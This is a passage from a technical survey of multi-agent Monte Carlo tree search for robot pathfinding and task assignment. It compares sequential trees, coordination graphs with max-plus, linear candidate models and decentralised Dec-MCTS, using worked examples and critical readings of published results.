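In the corridor, A is in cell 3, B is in cell 4, and the base policy is to head for the goal. If A goes left, goes right or waits, the agents end up face to face and the return is 0. If A goes down into the side cell, B passes, A then follows its own path, and the return is 0.77, the best possible. The program therefore chooses down for A and then left for B, after comparing seven options in total.

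One step earlier, however, with A in cell 2 and B in cell 4, the method gives no guidance because every option returns 0. After any of them, the agents go back to heading for their goals and block each other. A tree search can also vary later moves, so it can find that A should enter cell 3 and then step aside. Bertsekas also points out that the method cannot improve a policy in which each agent's action is already the best reply to the others', even if a coordinated change would be better.

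The agents have to choose in turn. In an example by Bertsekas, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The cost is 0 if their choices differ, 1 if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 1. Under the base policy, both choose 0. If each agent improves its choice without knowing the other's new choice, both switch to 1 and the cost doubles. If they choose in turn, the first switches, the second doesn't, and the cost falls to 0. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) notes that choosing in turn rules out running the agents' computations in parallel. In its experiments on when to restart copies of a computer service, choosing in turn performed about as well as comparing all the joint actions, despite a weaker guarantee.

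### Tests on crowded maps

Pitanov and colleagues applied the sequential tree to pathfinding in 2023, using UCT to choose actions at every level. They discounted rewards once per joint action, so that the extra levels would not discount a reward further. If a new node left some agents without an action, the search picked random ones to complete the joint action before continuing the simulation.

They also changed the reward, because random moves so rarely reach a goal. The program finds each agent's shortest path, ignoring the other agents, and places a subgoal two steps along it. It sets a new subgoal when the agent reaches the old one or strays two steps from it. The team's reward at each step is

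$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_t^{i}, \qquad r_t^{i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if agent } i \text{ reaches its goal}\\ 0.1 & \text{if agent } i \text{ reaches its subgoal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The subgoals draw agents along their paths, but an agent loses little by stepping aside to let another one through.

Pitanov and colleagues used two sets of 100 maps. The first contained random 16×16 grids, chosen from 2,000 as the hardest based on how much the agents' paths crossed. Most of these grids had a single central passage. The second contained 15×15 mazes, not selected for difficulty. Each search ran 1,000 iterations, and episodes lasted up to 64 steps. Agents disappeared on reaching their goals, which made the problems easier because they could no longer block others. The table gives the individual success rate followed by the cooperative success rate.

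| Maps | Agents | MCTS over joint actions | Sequential MCTS | Sequential MCTS with subgoals | Replanned shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.43 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
| Random | 8 | 0.29 / 0 | 0.48 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.39 |
| Random | 16 | 0.24 / 0 | 0.40 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.40 / 0 |
| Maze | 4 | 0.39 / 0 | 0.54 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
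| Maze | 8 | 0.32 / 0 | 0.55 / 0 | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.54 |
| Maze | 16 | 0.22 / 0 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.07 |

Sequential choice alone brought a modest improvement. With four agents on the random maps, it raised individual success from 0.31 to 0.43, while cooperative success fell from 0.04 to 0. That fall is about four episodes in a hundred, too few to show that it made cooperation worse. But without subgoals, sequential choice never got the whole team to its goals in any of the six settings, because a smaller branching factor helps little when nearly every simulation returns 0. Adding subgoals raised both rates to 1.0 with four agents.

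The episode lengths also support this. The stated definition counts an episode as 64 steps if any agent fails to arrive, yet the reported averages are far below 64 even where no team succeeded. They make sense if they are averages over agents, with 64 steps counted for each agent that failed. On that reading, with four agents on random maps, the agents that arrived under sequential MCTS without subgoals took about 11 steps. With subgoals, all the agents arrived, in 18.8 steps on average. The agents that arrived without subgoals were therefore apparently mostly those whose goals were close by.

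The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the subgoals, because the version with subgoals also cut its simulations off after ten steps. That limit probably does not explain its success, since Pitanov and colleagues report that it made the other versions significantly worse. More seriously, they did not test subgoals with joint actions, so their results can't show how much sequential choice contributes once the reward is informative. With sixteen agents, it is hard to see how 1,000 simulations could be enough to choose among 150 billion joint actions, but with four agents the difference might be small.

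Sequential choice did not save time either. For sixteen agents, choosing a joint action took 12.1 seconds with the ordinary tree and 12.7 with the sequential one. The version with subgoals took 4.2 seconds because its simulations were short, and the replanning agents took 0.02 seconds. At 4.2 seconds per step, a full episode of 64 steps would take about four and a half minutes.

Those replanning agents are a weak baseline because they cannot agree on who should yield. Standley noted in 2010 that a similar method, Local Repair A*, often ends in cycles and deadlock. Pitanov and colleagues showed that MCTS can resolve conflicts, since it beat the replanning agents, but they did not compare it with a dedicated multi-agent solver.

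Even with subgoals, cooperative success on the random maps fell to 0.21 with sixteen agents. Much of this drop comes from requiring every agent to arrive. If each of sixteen agents arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all of them arrive with probability 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19. For the whole team to arrive with probability 0.9, each agent would need to arrive with probability of about 0.993.

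The scale of the reward may also have contributed. In a team of sixteen, one subgoal adds about 0.006 to the return, while the exploration bonus in the paper's version of UCT is about 0.26 for an action with 200 of 1,000 visits. An agent's good moves are therefore hard to distinguish from its bad ones, and the search tends to spread its simulations evenly.

### Assigning tasks to several robots

Ren, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Monte Carlo Tree Search for Makespan-Efficient Object Rearrangement in Cluttered Spaces*, use a central tree for two to four robots that carry objects to new places. Some objects block other objects' destinations, so a robot may first have to move one to a temporary spot. Each branch of the tree assigns tasks to the whole team, rather than each robot having its own level. The robots' choices are still spread out over time, because a robot carrying an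 object keeps its task and only idle robots get new ones.

The program also considers each set of objects the idle robots could fetch, rather than every possible assignment of objects to robots. Within each set, it sends the robots to the nearest objects. With ten objects and four idle robots, there are 210 sets, compared with 5,040 ways of assigning a different object to each robot. The program creates a fixed number of child nodes from these sets.

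A version of conflict-based search then plans collision-free paths. The program follows these paths until waiting any longer would leave a robot that has finished its task too little time for its next one. It then creates a new node and assigns new tasks, while the slower robots continue with theirs.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on 480 simulated problems, each with four to ten objects and a limit of 300 seconds. The table shows the results for ten objects and four robots. Planning times and makespans are averages over the solved problems only.

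| Method | Problems solved | Planning time | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 40.9 s | 219 |
| MCTS, all robots wait for the slowest | 91.7% | 55.0 s | 278 |
| MCTS, new tasks as soon as any robot finishes | 79.2% | 139.0 s | 218 |
| Random assignments, all robots wait | 100% | 0.9 s | 362 |
| Uniform-cost search instead of MCTS | 0% | – | – |

Letting robots choose at different times shortened the makespan by about a fifth compared with making them all wait. Assigning new tasks whenever any robot finished gave equally short plans, but more than tripled the planning time and left a fifth of the problems unsolved. Ren and colleagues did not test a tree with one robot per level, so their results don't show which way of splitting the joint choice is better.

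The random planner also solved all of these problems and took under a second, so the search's 40 extra seconds were worthwhile only if the shorter plan saved more than 40 seconds when carried out. In five trials with two real robots and four objects, planning took 0.45 seconds on average and carrying out the plan took 383 seconds.

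## Splitting the team's value into smaller parts

In the sequential tree, the pair of moves that resolves a conflict gets a useful average only if the two agents involved choose early. A program can avoid this dependence on order by keeping averages for pairs of agents. Eight agents with five actions each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of moves, so 700 averages replace the 390,625 needed to cover every combination of the whole team's moves. Every simulation updates one average for each pair of agents. After 1,000 evenly spread simulations, each average is based on about 40 results, regardless of the order of the agents.

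To choose a joint action from such averages, the program treats the team's value as a sum:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{i} Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

$Q_i$ is the value of agent $i$'s action by itself, and $Q_{ij}$ adjusts for what agents $i$ and $j$ do together. $E$ is the set of edges of the coordination graph, which has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions affect each other's payoff. The sum can also include terms for larger groups, but a term for $k$ agents with $d$ actions each needs a table of $d^k$ entries.

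### A case with three robots

Robots A, B and C can each go or wait. B's next move would cross the paths of both A and C. A and C are too far apart to affect each other, so the coordination graph is the chain A–B–C. Going is worth 3 to A, 4 to B and 3 to C, and waiting is worth 0. The team loses 5 if A and B both go, and another 5 if B and C both go. If each robot looks only at its own gain, all three go and the team's total is 10 − 10 = 0.

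Variable elimination finds the best joint action by removing one agent at a time. Before removing an agent, it records that agent's best reply to each choice its neighbours could make.

1. It removes A. If B goes, A should wait, which is worth 0, since going would be worth 3 − 5 = −2. If B waits, A should go, which is worth 3.
2. It removes C, with the same results.
3. Only B is left. Going is worth 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 and waiting is worth 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so B waits.
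4. It looks up the recorded replies. Since B waits, A and C go, and the team's total is 6.

With three robots, variable elimination takes at least as much work as checking all eight joint actions. But in a chain of sixteen agents with five actions each, it compares 380 options instead of 150 billion.

The order in which the program removes agents affects how much computation it needs. If it removed B first, it would have to record B's best reply to every combination of A's and C's actions, which links two robots that had no edge between them. If an agent has ten neighbours and every agent has five actions, removing that agent first requires a table of 9.8 million entries, while removing the neighbours first requires ten tables of five entries. In general, the computation grows as $n\,d^{w}$, where the "induced width" $w$ reflects the largest group of agents that the program has to consider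 together. If every agent affects every other, no order helps, and the computation is again exponential in the number of agents.

Max-plus is an alternative in which neighbouring agents exchange messages. Agent $i$ sends agent $j$ one number for each of $j$'s possible actions:

$$m_{i\to j}(y) = \max_{x}\Big[\,Q_i(x) + Q_{ij}(x,y) + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}(x)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the action of $j$ that the number refers to, $x$ runs over $i$'s own actions, and the sum covers the messages from $i$'s other neighbours. In a chain, the number is the best total that $i$ and the agents beyond it can achieve if $j$ takes that action. A's message to B is therefore 0 if B goes and 3 if B waits, and C's is the same. B adds both messages to its own value, gets 4 for going and 6 for waiting, and waits. B's message to A is 3 if A goes, because B would then wait while C went, and 4 if A waits, because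 B would then go. A adds its own 3 for going, gets 6 for going and 4 for waiting, and goes, as does C.

When several joint actions are equally good, the agents also need a way to break ties. Suppose there are only two robots, each gains 3 by going, and the team loses 5 if both go. After exchanging messages, each robot finds that going and waiting both lead to a team total of 3, so they may both go. Variable elimination avoids this because it fixes one robot's action before looking up the other's best response.

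If the graph has no cycles, the messages stop changing after a finite number of rounds and give the best joint action. Cycles remove this guarantee because a message can travel round one and return to its sender. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, subtract each message's average before sending it, which often makes the messages stop changing. The work per round grows in proportion to the number of edges, and the program can stop after any round and use the best joint action found so far.

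### Pair averages inside the search tree

Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, were the first to combine a coordination graph with MCTS. Their agents receive noisy observations of a hidden state but share them all, so one program can plan for the whole team. At each node of the tree, the program keeps a count $n_{a_e}$ and an average $Q_e(a_e)$ for every combination of actions $a_e$ of every group $e$ of linked agents. It then selects the joint action that maximises

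$$\sum_{e}\left[Q_e(a_e) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N+1)}{n_{a_e}}}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the node. This is a sum of small tables, so variable elimination can find the maximum.

After each simulation, the program includes the whole team's return in every group's average, so the sum of these averages counts some value more than once. In the example with three robots and even sampling, "A goes, B waits" averages 4.5, because the total is 3 or 6 depending on C, and "B waits, C goes" also averages 4.5. The best joint action therefore scores 9 instead of 6, but it still ranks first. The ranking can go wrong because B belongs to both groups and its influence counts twice. If going were worth 5.8 to B, it would still be best for A and C to go, for a total of 6, but the program would score that at 9 and "only B goes" higher, at 9.6.

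Amato and Oliehoek proved that the program eventually finds the best joint action if the groups do not overlap and it samples each group's actions independently. If groups overlap, the loss stays small as long as the shared agents have little influence on each group's value. They could not prove that the exploration formula samples independently, so their guarantee does not cover the full search.

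They also tested "factored trees", which give each group its own tree containing only that group's actions and observations. This greatly reduces the number of histories to distinguish, but each tree lacks information that the other groups have. They proved that this version may fail to converge.

In the main test, agents choose which of several burning houses to fight. Ten agents have 59,049 joint actions, but splitting the value across nine overlapping pairs requires only 81 averages. Ordinary search was only slightly better than random with ten agents, and both factored versions did much better. With four agents and 81 joint actions, ordinary search did worst on small budgets and best on large ones. Large budgets gave it enough simulations to evaluate every joint action, and it made no approximation. The version with pair averages in a single tree came close to it, while factored trees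 levelled off at a lower performance. On a problem in which sensors track a moving target, factored trees settled on poor solutions because the separate trees did not retain where the target had been. Splitting the value therefore helps most when the budget is small compared with the number of joint actions.

### Graphs that change with the state

Two robots need to coordinate only while they are close, so the edges of the graph should change as they move. Changing edges are hard to handle with variable elimination, because an elimination order that suits one graph may produce huge tables for the next. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) replaces variable elimination with max-plus in a method called Factored Value MCTS with Max-Plus.

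For each state in the tree, their program stores a count and an average for every action of every agent and for every pair of actions on every edge. Their largest test has 48 drones, each with ten actions and an average of 11.8 neighbours. This gives about 283 edges and 28,800 averages per state, compared with 10⁴⁸ joint actions. The simulator gives each agent a separate reward, and each edge stores the average sum of its two agents' returns. The return of an agent with three neighbours is therefore counted four times in the total, once by itself and once on each edge.

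The exploration bonus for a joint action does not split into terms for agents and edges, so Choudhury and colleagues had to devise a substitute. Adding a bonus to every message fails on graphs with cycles. In a triangle of agents, a message collects the same bonuses again each time it goes round, so the total bonus grows with the number of rounds. They instead add a bonus when each agent makes its final choice:

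$$\text{agent } i \text{ chooses the } x \text{ that maximises } \; Q_i(x) + \sum_{k} m_{k\to i}(x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N_i(x)}}$$

The sum covers the messages from all of $i$'s neighbours, and $N_i(x)$ is the number of times the search has tried action $x$ for agent $i$ in this state.

Choudhury and colleagues first tested the method on SysAdmin, a benchmark in which each agent looks after one machine in a network and decides at each step whether to reboot it. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail, and the team earns a reward for every finished process. Ordinary MCTS ran out of memory with more than eight machines. With 32 machines in a ring, max-plus took about 16 seconds per action and variable elimination took about 35, with similar returns. They concluded that max-plus "strictly dominates" variable elimination in the trade-off between performance and time.

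The journal version, *Scalable Online Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), does not support so strong a claim. On the ring, variable elimination improved greatly with a larger exploration constant. Across the search settings tested, its average return ranged from roughly 30 to 60, while that of max-plus stayed between 46 and 47. This may be partly because a ring is a cycle, and max-plus may not find the best joint action on a cycle. On the other two network shapes, the two methods' best results were similar.

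Their second test is closer to pathfinding. Drones fly over a grid to one of four vehicles and board it, and if two drones try to enter the same cell, neither moves. The graph links drones that are close together and drones with the same destination. With eight drones, max-plus took about 1 second per action and variable elimination took about 40 seconds. On larger teams, ordinary MCTS and variable elimination ran out of memory, while max-plus solved problems with 48 drones. Choudhury and colleagues note that variable elimination could store the graph differently but would still be slow. They compared their method only with other general planners and a simple learning method, so the test doesn't show how it compares with a pathfinding solver such as LaCAM. Someone also has to choose in advance which agents the graph links.

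### The climbing game

A small game called the climbing game shows what each kind of approximation can miss. Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the payoff in that cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is row 1 with column 1, but either agent risks −30 if it makes its part of that choice alone.

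Suppose a program gives each row and each column a number and predicts each payoff as the sum of the two. The least-squares fit to all nine cells depends on the row and column averages. The rows average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and the columns average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. The program therefore picks row 3 and column 3, where the payoff is 5. It predicts 8.8 for that cell and −9.2 for the cell with the payoff of 11.

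Improving one agent's action at a time does slightly better. Starting from a payoff of 5, agent 2 switches to column 2 for 6, and agent 1 then switches to row 2 for 7. The process stops there, because any further change by one agent lowers the payoff. Moving from 7 to 11 requires both agents to change their actions.

Böhmer and colleagues illustrate this difficulty, called relative overgeneralisation, with two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. They succeed if they attack together, but a hunter who attacks alone is injured. While both are still learning, each acts unpredictably, so attacking brings the other a low average reward and both learn not to attack. Böhmer and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the terms of a coordination graph. Of the methods they compared, only this one solved the harder versions of such a hunting task.

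A pair term solves the climbing game because it holds all nine payoffs, but adding each agent's average payoff for its own action can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the program of Choudhury and colleagues has sampled all nine cells equally, and each agent receives half the payoff. The cell that pays 11 then scores 11 − 3.2 − 3.2 ≈ 4.7, and the cell that pays 5 scores 5 + 1.8 + 0.8 ≈ 7.7, so the program picks the cell that pays 5. In their SysAdmin tests, however, including these averages improved the results.

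### Candidate sets and a linear model

A tree search can also keep a small set of candidate joint actions at each node and compare only those. In progressive widening, this set grows with the number of visits to the node. If it grows as the square root of that number, for example, a node with 1,000 visits has about 32 branches. Amato and Oliehoek point out that progressive widening doesn't use results from one joint action to judge another, so it may need many simulations before the set includes the right one.

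Tang, Chen and Lan (2025), in *MALinZero*, choose new candidates with a model that does carry over such results. They represent a joint action as a vector $a$ with one entry for each action of each agent. The entry is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise. The predicted return is $\langle\theta,a\rangle$, the sum of one learned number per agent. With eight agents and ten actions each, the model has 80 numbers to learn, compared with 100 million joint actions. The selection rule, called LinUCT, is

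$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } \; \langle\hat\theta,a\rangle + \beta\,\sqrt{a^{\top}V^{-1}a}$$

The matrix $V$ records which individual actions the search has tried and in what combinations. The second term is therefore an exploration bonus, which is largest for joint actions the model has little evidence about.

When the search first reaches a node, it samples a few candidate joint actions from a learned policy. On later visits, it looks for the highest-scoring joint action among all possible ones, including those not yet in the tree, and adds it as a new branch. Once the node is full, the search chooses only among the existing branches. The exploration bonus makes the agents' choices interdependent, so finding the highest score exactly is hard. Tang and colleagues cite approximation methods that guarantee about 63% of the maximum score, including the bonus, but this guarantee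 does not apply to the team's return.

They also prove a bound on regret, the total return lost compared with always choosing the best joint action. After $T$ steps, the regret is of order $nd\sqrt{\mu T}\,\ln T$, where $\mu$ limits how sharply the model's loss function can curve. The bound depends on $nd$ rather than $d^n$, but it assumes that the true return is a sum of one number per agent plus noise, which is false in the climbing game.

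For other kinds of return, Tang and colleagues let the model penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. This can change which cell the model ranks first, because a sum of single-agent numbers can put any one cell on top even if it can't reproduce all nine payoffs. If underestimates are penalised far more than overestimates in every cell of the climbing game, the best fit gives the rows 0, −3 and −2 and the columns 11, 10 and 7. The program then picks row 1 and column 1, for the full payoff of 11, but it also predicts 10 for the next cell, where the payoff is −30. Tang and colleagues suggest penalising overestimates more heavily when a result is poor, which would lower the values for row 1 and column 1, so whether the method finds 11 depends on the weights. In their tests on matrix games, results got worse when they replaced the weighted loss with ordinary squared error, and also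 when they stopped adding new candidates.

### Changes by two agents at once

NonZero (2026), a later method from the same group, adds candidates by changing the actions of one or two agents in an existing candidate. With eight agents and ten actions each, a joint action has 72 neighbours that differ in one agent's action and 2,268 that differ in two. Tang and colleagues rank changes by one agent by their predicted gain. For changes $u$ and $v$ by two different agents, they use the mixed difference

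$$\Delta^2_{u,v} = Q(a^{(u,v)}) - Q(a^{(u)}) - Q(a^{(v)}) + Q(a)$$

where $a^{(u)}$ is the joint action after change $u$ alone and $a^{(u,v)}$ is the joint action after both. It measures how much more the two changes are worth together than separately. In the climbing game, moving from the cell that pays 7 to the one that pays 11 has a mixed difference of 11 + 30 + 30 + 7 = 78. Each change alone loses 37, so the two together gain 78 − 37 − 37 = 4. A search that compares changes by one agent never finds this gain, but the mixed difference makes the pair of changes stand out.

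To score candidates with little computation, NonZero uses a model of the form $c\,\operatorname{asinh}(\alpha z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of features of the joint action. The asinh function is nonlinear but always increases with $z$, so it never changes which of two joint actions ranks higher. If $z$ adds up one number per agent, as Tang and colleagues' description suggests, the model ranks the columns in the same order whichever row agent 1 picks. In the climbing game, column 1 is better than column 2 in row 1 but worse in row 2, so such a model can't represent the payoffs. NonZero also learns a separate reward model, which it uses to compute mixed differences when it updates a node. Whether it would find the payoff of 11 depends on how far the new candidates reflect that reward model.

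The guarantee for NonZero is also local, since it concerns joint actions that no change by one or two agents can improve by more than a small tolerance. Tang and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps the search spends on other joint actions grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. Halving the fraction of such steps therefore takes about sixteen times as many steps in total. The proof assumes that changes by one or two agents have bounded effects, and that the size of a mixed difference does not vary too much when a third agent changes its action.

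Such a joint action may be far from the best. For example, if four agents fill a 2×2 grid and are all waiting, any change by only one or two of them is illegal, so a search limited to those changes would never find the rotation.

Both methods were tested on MatGame, in which agents choose actions and receive a shared payoff from a large table. The main baseline was MAZero, an earlier multi-agent tree search that samples its candidates from a learned policy. The two papers report identical figures for MAZero, so their results can be compared, although neither table compares the two newer methods directly. The results below are for eight agents with ten actions each. "Linear" means the payoff is the sum of one number per agent.

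| Payoffs | Steps | MAZero | MALinZero | NonZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 618.8 ± 16.9 | 637.1 ± 15.8 | 641.3 ± 16.4 |
| Linear | 2,000 | 692.7 ± 14.5 | 705.2 ± 15.7 | 712.4 ± 16.2 |
| Non-linear | 1,000 | 615.2 ± 18.7 | 630.1 ± 16.3 | 637.2 ± 17.1 |
| Non-linear | 2,000 | 672.3 ± 16.1 | 693.4 ± 15.6 | 697.1 ± 16.4 |

Both methods beat MAZero by 2 to 4% in these settings. NonZero leads MALinZero by only four to seven points, well within the reported spread of about sixteen. If NonZero's advantage came from finding coordinated changes, its lead should be larger on the non-linear payoffs. It is larger after 1,000 steps but not after 2,000.

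The gains are larger on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights a computer-controlled army. Each method won more than 95% of battles on three maps and needed 50 to 70% fewer training steps than MAZero to reach the same win rate. On a harder version with random starting positions and mixed unit types, each roughly doubled the win rate of competing methods on two maps and nearly doubled it on the third. These results come from three training runs per method. They reflect both the search and the neural networks trained with it, so they don't measure how much the search would improve results if the networks were the same.

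### Values that pairs cannot express

Some team values cannot be written as a sum of single-agent and pair terms. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a parity game. Each of three agents picks 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if an even number of agents pick 1, and 0 otherwise.

The proof adds up the payoffs of all eight joint actions, with a plus sign if an even number of agents pick 1 and a minus sign if an odd number do. A term that depends on only one or two agents contributes nothing to this total, because switching an agent it ignores flips the sign but leaves the term unchanged, so its contributions cancel in pairs. Any payoff that is a sum of such terms therefore has a total of 0. In the parity game, the four joint actions that pay 1 all have a plus sign, so the total is 4. Gupta and colleagues print −2 because they give three of the four the wrong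 sign, but the proof works for any nonzero total. The same argument covers larger teams, since the other agents' actions can be held fixed.

If the search samples the parity game evenly, every pair of actions averages ½, because the third agent makes the number even half the time. These pair averages give no reason to prefer any joint action, at least until the search repeats some joint actions more than others. Terms for three agents would solve this game, but the number of possible groups and the size of each table grow quickly with group size.

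The parity game is easy for NonZero, however, because it changes the actions of one or two agents at a time, and any change by one agent turns a losing joint action into a winning one. More generally, a program can choose well without representing every value exactly, as long as it ranks a good joint action first.

Gupta and colleagues also criticise methods that learn pair terms but let each agent act on its own term alone. In one of their examples with two agents, each agent's own term is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, and the pair term adds 3 if both choose action 0. Acting separately, both agents choose action 1 and the team gets 2, although it would get 3 if both chose action 0. This criticism doesn't apply to the searches by Amato and Oliehoek or by Choudhury and colleagues, which look for the maximum of the whole sum.

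Pair terms work better for pathfinding than for the parity game, because vertex and edge conflicts always involve two agents. A conflict can still affect other agents. Suppose robot A is behind B, B is behind C, and a robot can advance only if the one ahead of it does. A then advances only if all three choose to go, and expressing this exactly takes a three-agent term. But a program with only pair terms can still find that all three should go if it penalises "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, C waits" and rewards each robot for going.

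## Separate searches that predict the other agents

Each agent can also search by itself, in a tree that contains only its own actions. Eight agents with five actions each need eight trees with five branches at each node, instead of one tree with 390,625. The agents can run their searches in parallel, and the rest of the team can carry on if one computer fails. But each agent has to predict the other seven agents' moves in every simulation, because they may be in the way, and a wrong prediction can lead it to choose a move that causes a conflict.

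### What to assume about the others

Suppose again that A is in cell 3 of the corridor and B is in cell 4. A can most simply assume that B will stand still, which is how the replanning agents of Pitanov and colleagues treated one another. Under that assumption, A cannot reach cell 5, so every move returns 0 and the search cannot rank the moves.

A could instead assume that B follows a fixed policy, such as heading for its goal. A's search then sends it into the side cell, as Bertsekas's method did. But if B makes the same assumption about A, it expects A to keep trying to move towards cell 4. Every move by B then returns 0, so B chooses arbitrarily and may not move left as A expects. The fixed policy can also be a neural network, as in two methods by Skrynnik and colleagues, MATS-LP and an earlier one that uses tree search only during training.

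Agents can learn such a policy by watching each other. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2020), in *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models*, train models of teammates on earlier runs and let only one agent update its models at a time. If all the agents updated at once, each agent's models would predict how its teammates used to behave. The method guarantees improvement from one round to the next if the models imitate the teammates perfectly.

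If the agents can communicate, each can announce its plan and the others can plan around it. But an agent may change its plan after announcing it. Without communication, an agent can assume that the others are searching too and simulate their choices along with its own.

### Exchanging probabilities of plans

Best, Cliff and colleagues (2019), in *Dec-MCTS*, let each robot announce several possible plans with a probability for each. They designed the method for teams that gather information, for example by viewing objects from different angles. Each robot repeats three phases:

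1. It grows its own tree. For each simulation, it draws one plan for every other robot from the latest probabilities it has received, completes its own plan with a rollout, and scores all the plans together.
2. It selects the most promising plans in its tree and adjusts their probabilities. A plan becomes more likely if it does better than the robot's average against the others' probable plans. A second term keeps the probabilities spread out at first, and the robot gradually weakens it.
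3. It sends its plans and probabilities to the other robots and stores any it receives. If no message arrives, it continues with the last one.

When time runs out, the robot takes its most probable plan, carries out the first action and usually plans again.

At the start of the corridor problem, each agent could plan either to yield in the side cell or to pass. If one yields and the other passes, the return is 0.62. If both yield or both pass, they block each other and the return is 0, assuming they stick to their plans. Suppose B announces a 60% probability of passing. Yielding is then worth 0.6 × 0.62 ≈ 0.37 to A, and passing is worth 0.4 × 0.62 ≈ 0.25, so A raises its probability of yielding and announces the new value. This makes passing more attractive to B, and the two agents move towards compatible plans. However, if both start at 60% for passing and update at the same moment, both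 shift towards yielding. They then reach compatible plans only once chance differences between their searches lead one to favour yielding and the other passing.

Because the predictions keep changing, old simulations become misleading. Best and colleagues therefore use a discounted form of UCT, which selects the child $j$ with the highest

$$\bar F_j(\gamma) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln t(\gamma)}{t_j(\gamma)}}$$

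$\bar F_j$ is the average score of child $j$, $t_j$ is the number of visits to that child, $t$ is the total number of visits to all the children, and $C_p$ sets the strength of exploration. In the average and both visit counts, a simulation from $u$ rounds ago counts $\gamma^u$ as much as the latest one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a simulation from 100 rounds ago counts about 37% as much.

Each robot scores a plan by its marginal contribution, which is the team's result with the plan minus the result if that robot did nothing. If another robot is certain to visit a region, a second visit adds nothing. The subtraction also removes much of the variation from the other robots' plans, which makes the effect of the robot's own choices clearer.

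In the main experiment, eight simulated robots had to visit as many valuable regions as possible within a limited travel distance. Each robot announced ten plans at a time. Best and colleagues compared Dec-MCTS with a central search that used a sequential tree. Over 100 random problems, Dec-MCTS collected a median of 7% more reward after 120 seconds and did better in 91% of cases. Best and colleagues attribute the improvement to Dec-MCTS's narrower trees, which it can search more deeply. Some of the advantage may come from extra computing power, since the separate searches ran in parallel and the central one mostly did not.

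Without any communication, the robots collected 31% less than the central search. Losing half the messages made no significant difference, and even with 97% lost, the robots did significantly better than with no communication. They seem to need some idea of each other's plans, but it can be out of date. However, the score in this test depends only on which regions the team visits, so two robots with incompatible plans duplicate some work, whereas in a corridor they would block each other.

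Best and colleagues prove that the tree search converges if the predictions change only a limited number of times, and that the probabilities approach a local optimum for a suitable set of plans. They don't claim that the whole method finds the best joint plan, because the tree search and the probabilities depend on each other.

Dec-MCTS can also commit to a poor plan too early. *Boltzmann-based Exploration for Robust Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of decisions in which the reward for stopping shrinks with each step, but the largest reward is at the end. UCT tends to stop early because of the falling rewards. The paper's method, CB-MCTS, chooses branches at random, with better ones more likely, and adds a bonus for branches where the choice is still open.

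In tests on four small grids with holes and two goals, where a second agent at the same goal earned nothing, CB-MCTS reached both goals up to 40% more often than Dec-MCTS. Agents that searched independently often went to the same goal, and so did agents that shared a central tree, so a single planner does not guarantee coordination with limited computation. In a second task, inspecting oil rigs, rewards were plentiful, and CB-MCTS performed about as well as Dec-MCTS with few simulations and better with more. CB-MCTS worked better on this task without the bonus, outperforming Dec-MCTS by 5 to 10%.

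### Scoring separate plans together

*Multiagent Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zerbel and Yliniemi, 2019) uses a simpler exchange. In each episode, every agent runs an ordinary MCTS cycle on its own tree and picks the best plan found so far. A simulator then runs all the plans together, and each agent updates its tree with a score from that joint run. The agents return to their starting positions and repeat the process. Because the joint run shows how their plans interact, the agents don't need to predict each other in advance.

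The score is again the team's result minus what it would have been without the agent. Zerbel and Yliniemi compared this score with giving each agent its own reward and with giving every agent the team's total. They used a 100×100 grid with 200 to 1,000 agents and as many goals as agents. Any agent could take any goal, but only the first to reach it earned points. After 500 episodes, the agents had captured the following shares of the goals, averaged over the team sizes.

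| Score used to update the trees | Goals captured |
|---|---|
| Agent's contribution to the team | 79.2% |
| Agent's own reward | 61.7% |
| Team's total reward | 38.6% |

Scoring plans by the team's total worked worst, probably because a single agent barely affects the total of a large team, so its good and bad plans get almost the same score. With 1,000 agents, this method stopped improving very early, while scoring by contribution was still improving after 500 episodes.

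However, scoring by contribution doesn't determine which agent should give way. If two agents go to the same goal, removing either one leaves the goal captured, so both contributions are zero. The plan then scores lower in both trees, and both agents may abandon the goal. The test was also easier than most pathfinding problems. As Pitanov and colleagues note, the grid had no obstacles, which makes collisions easier to avoid, and the agents did not have particular goals to reach.

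### Separate averages in a shared tree

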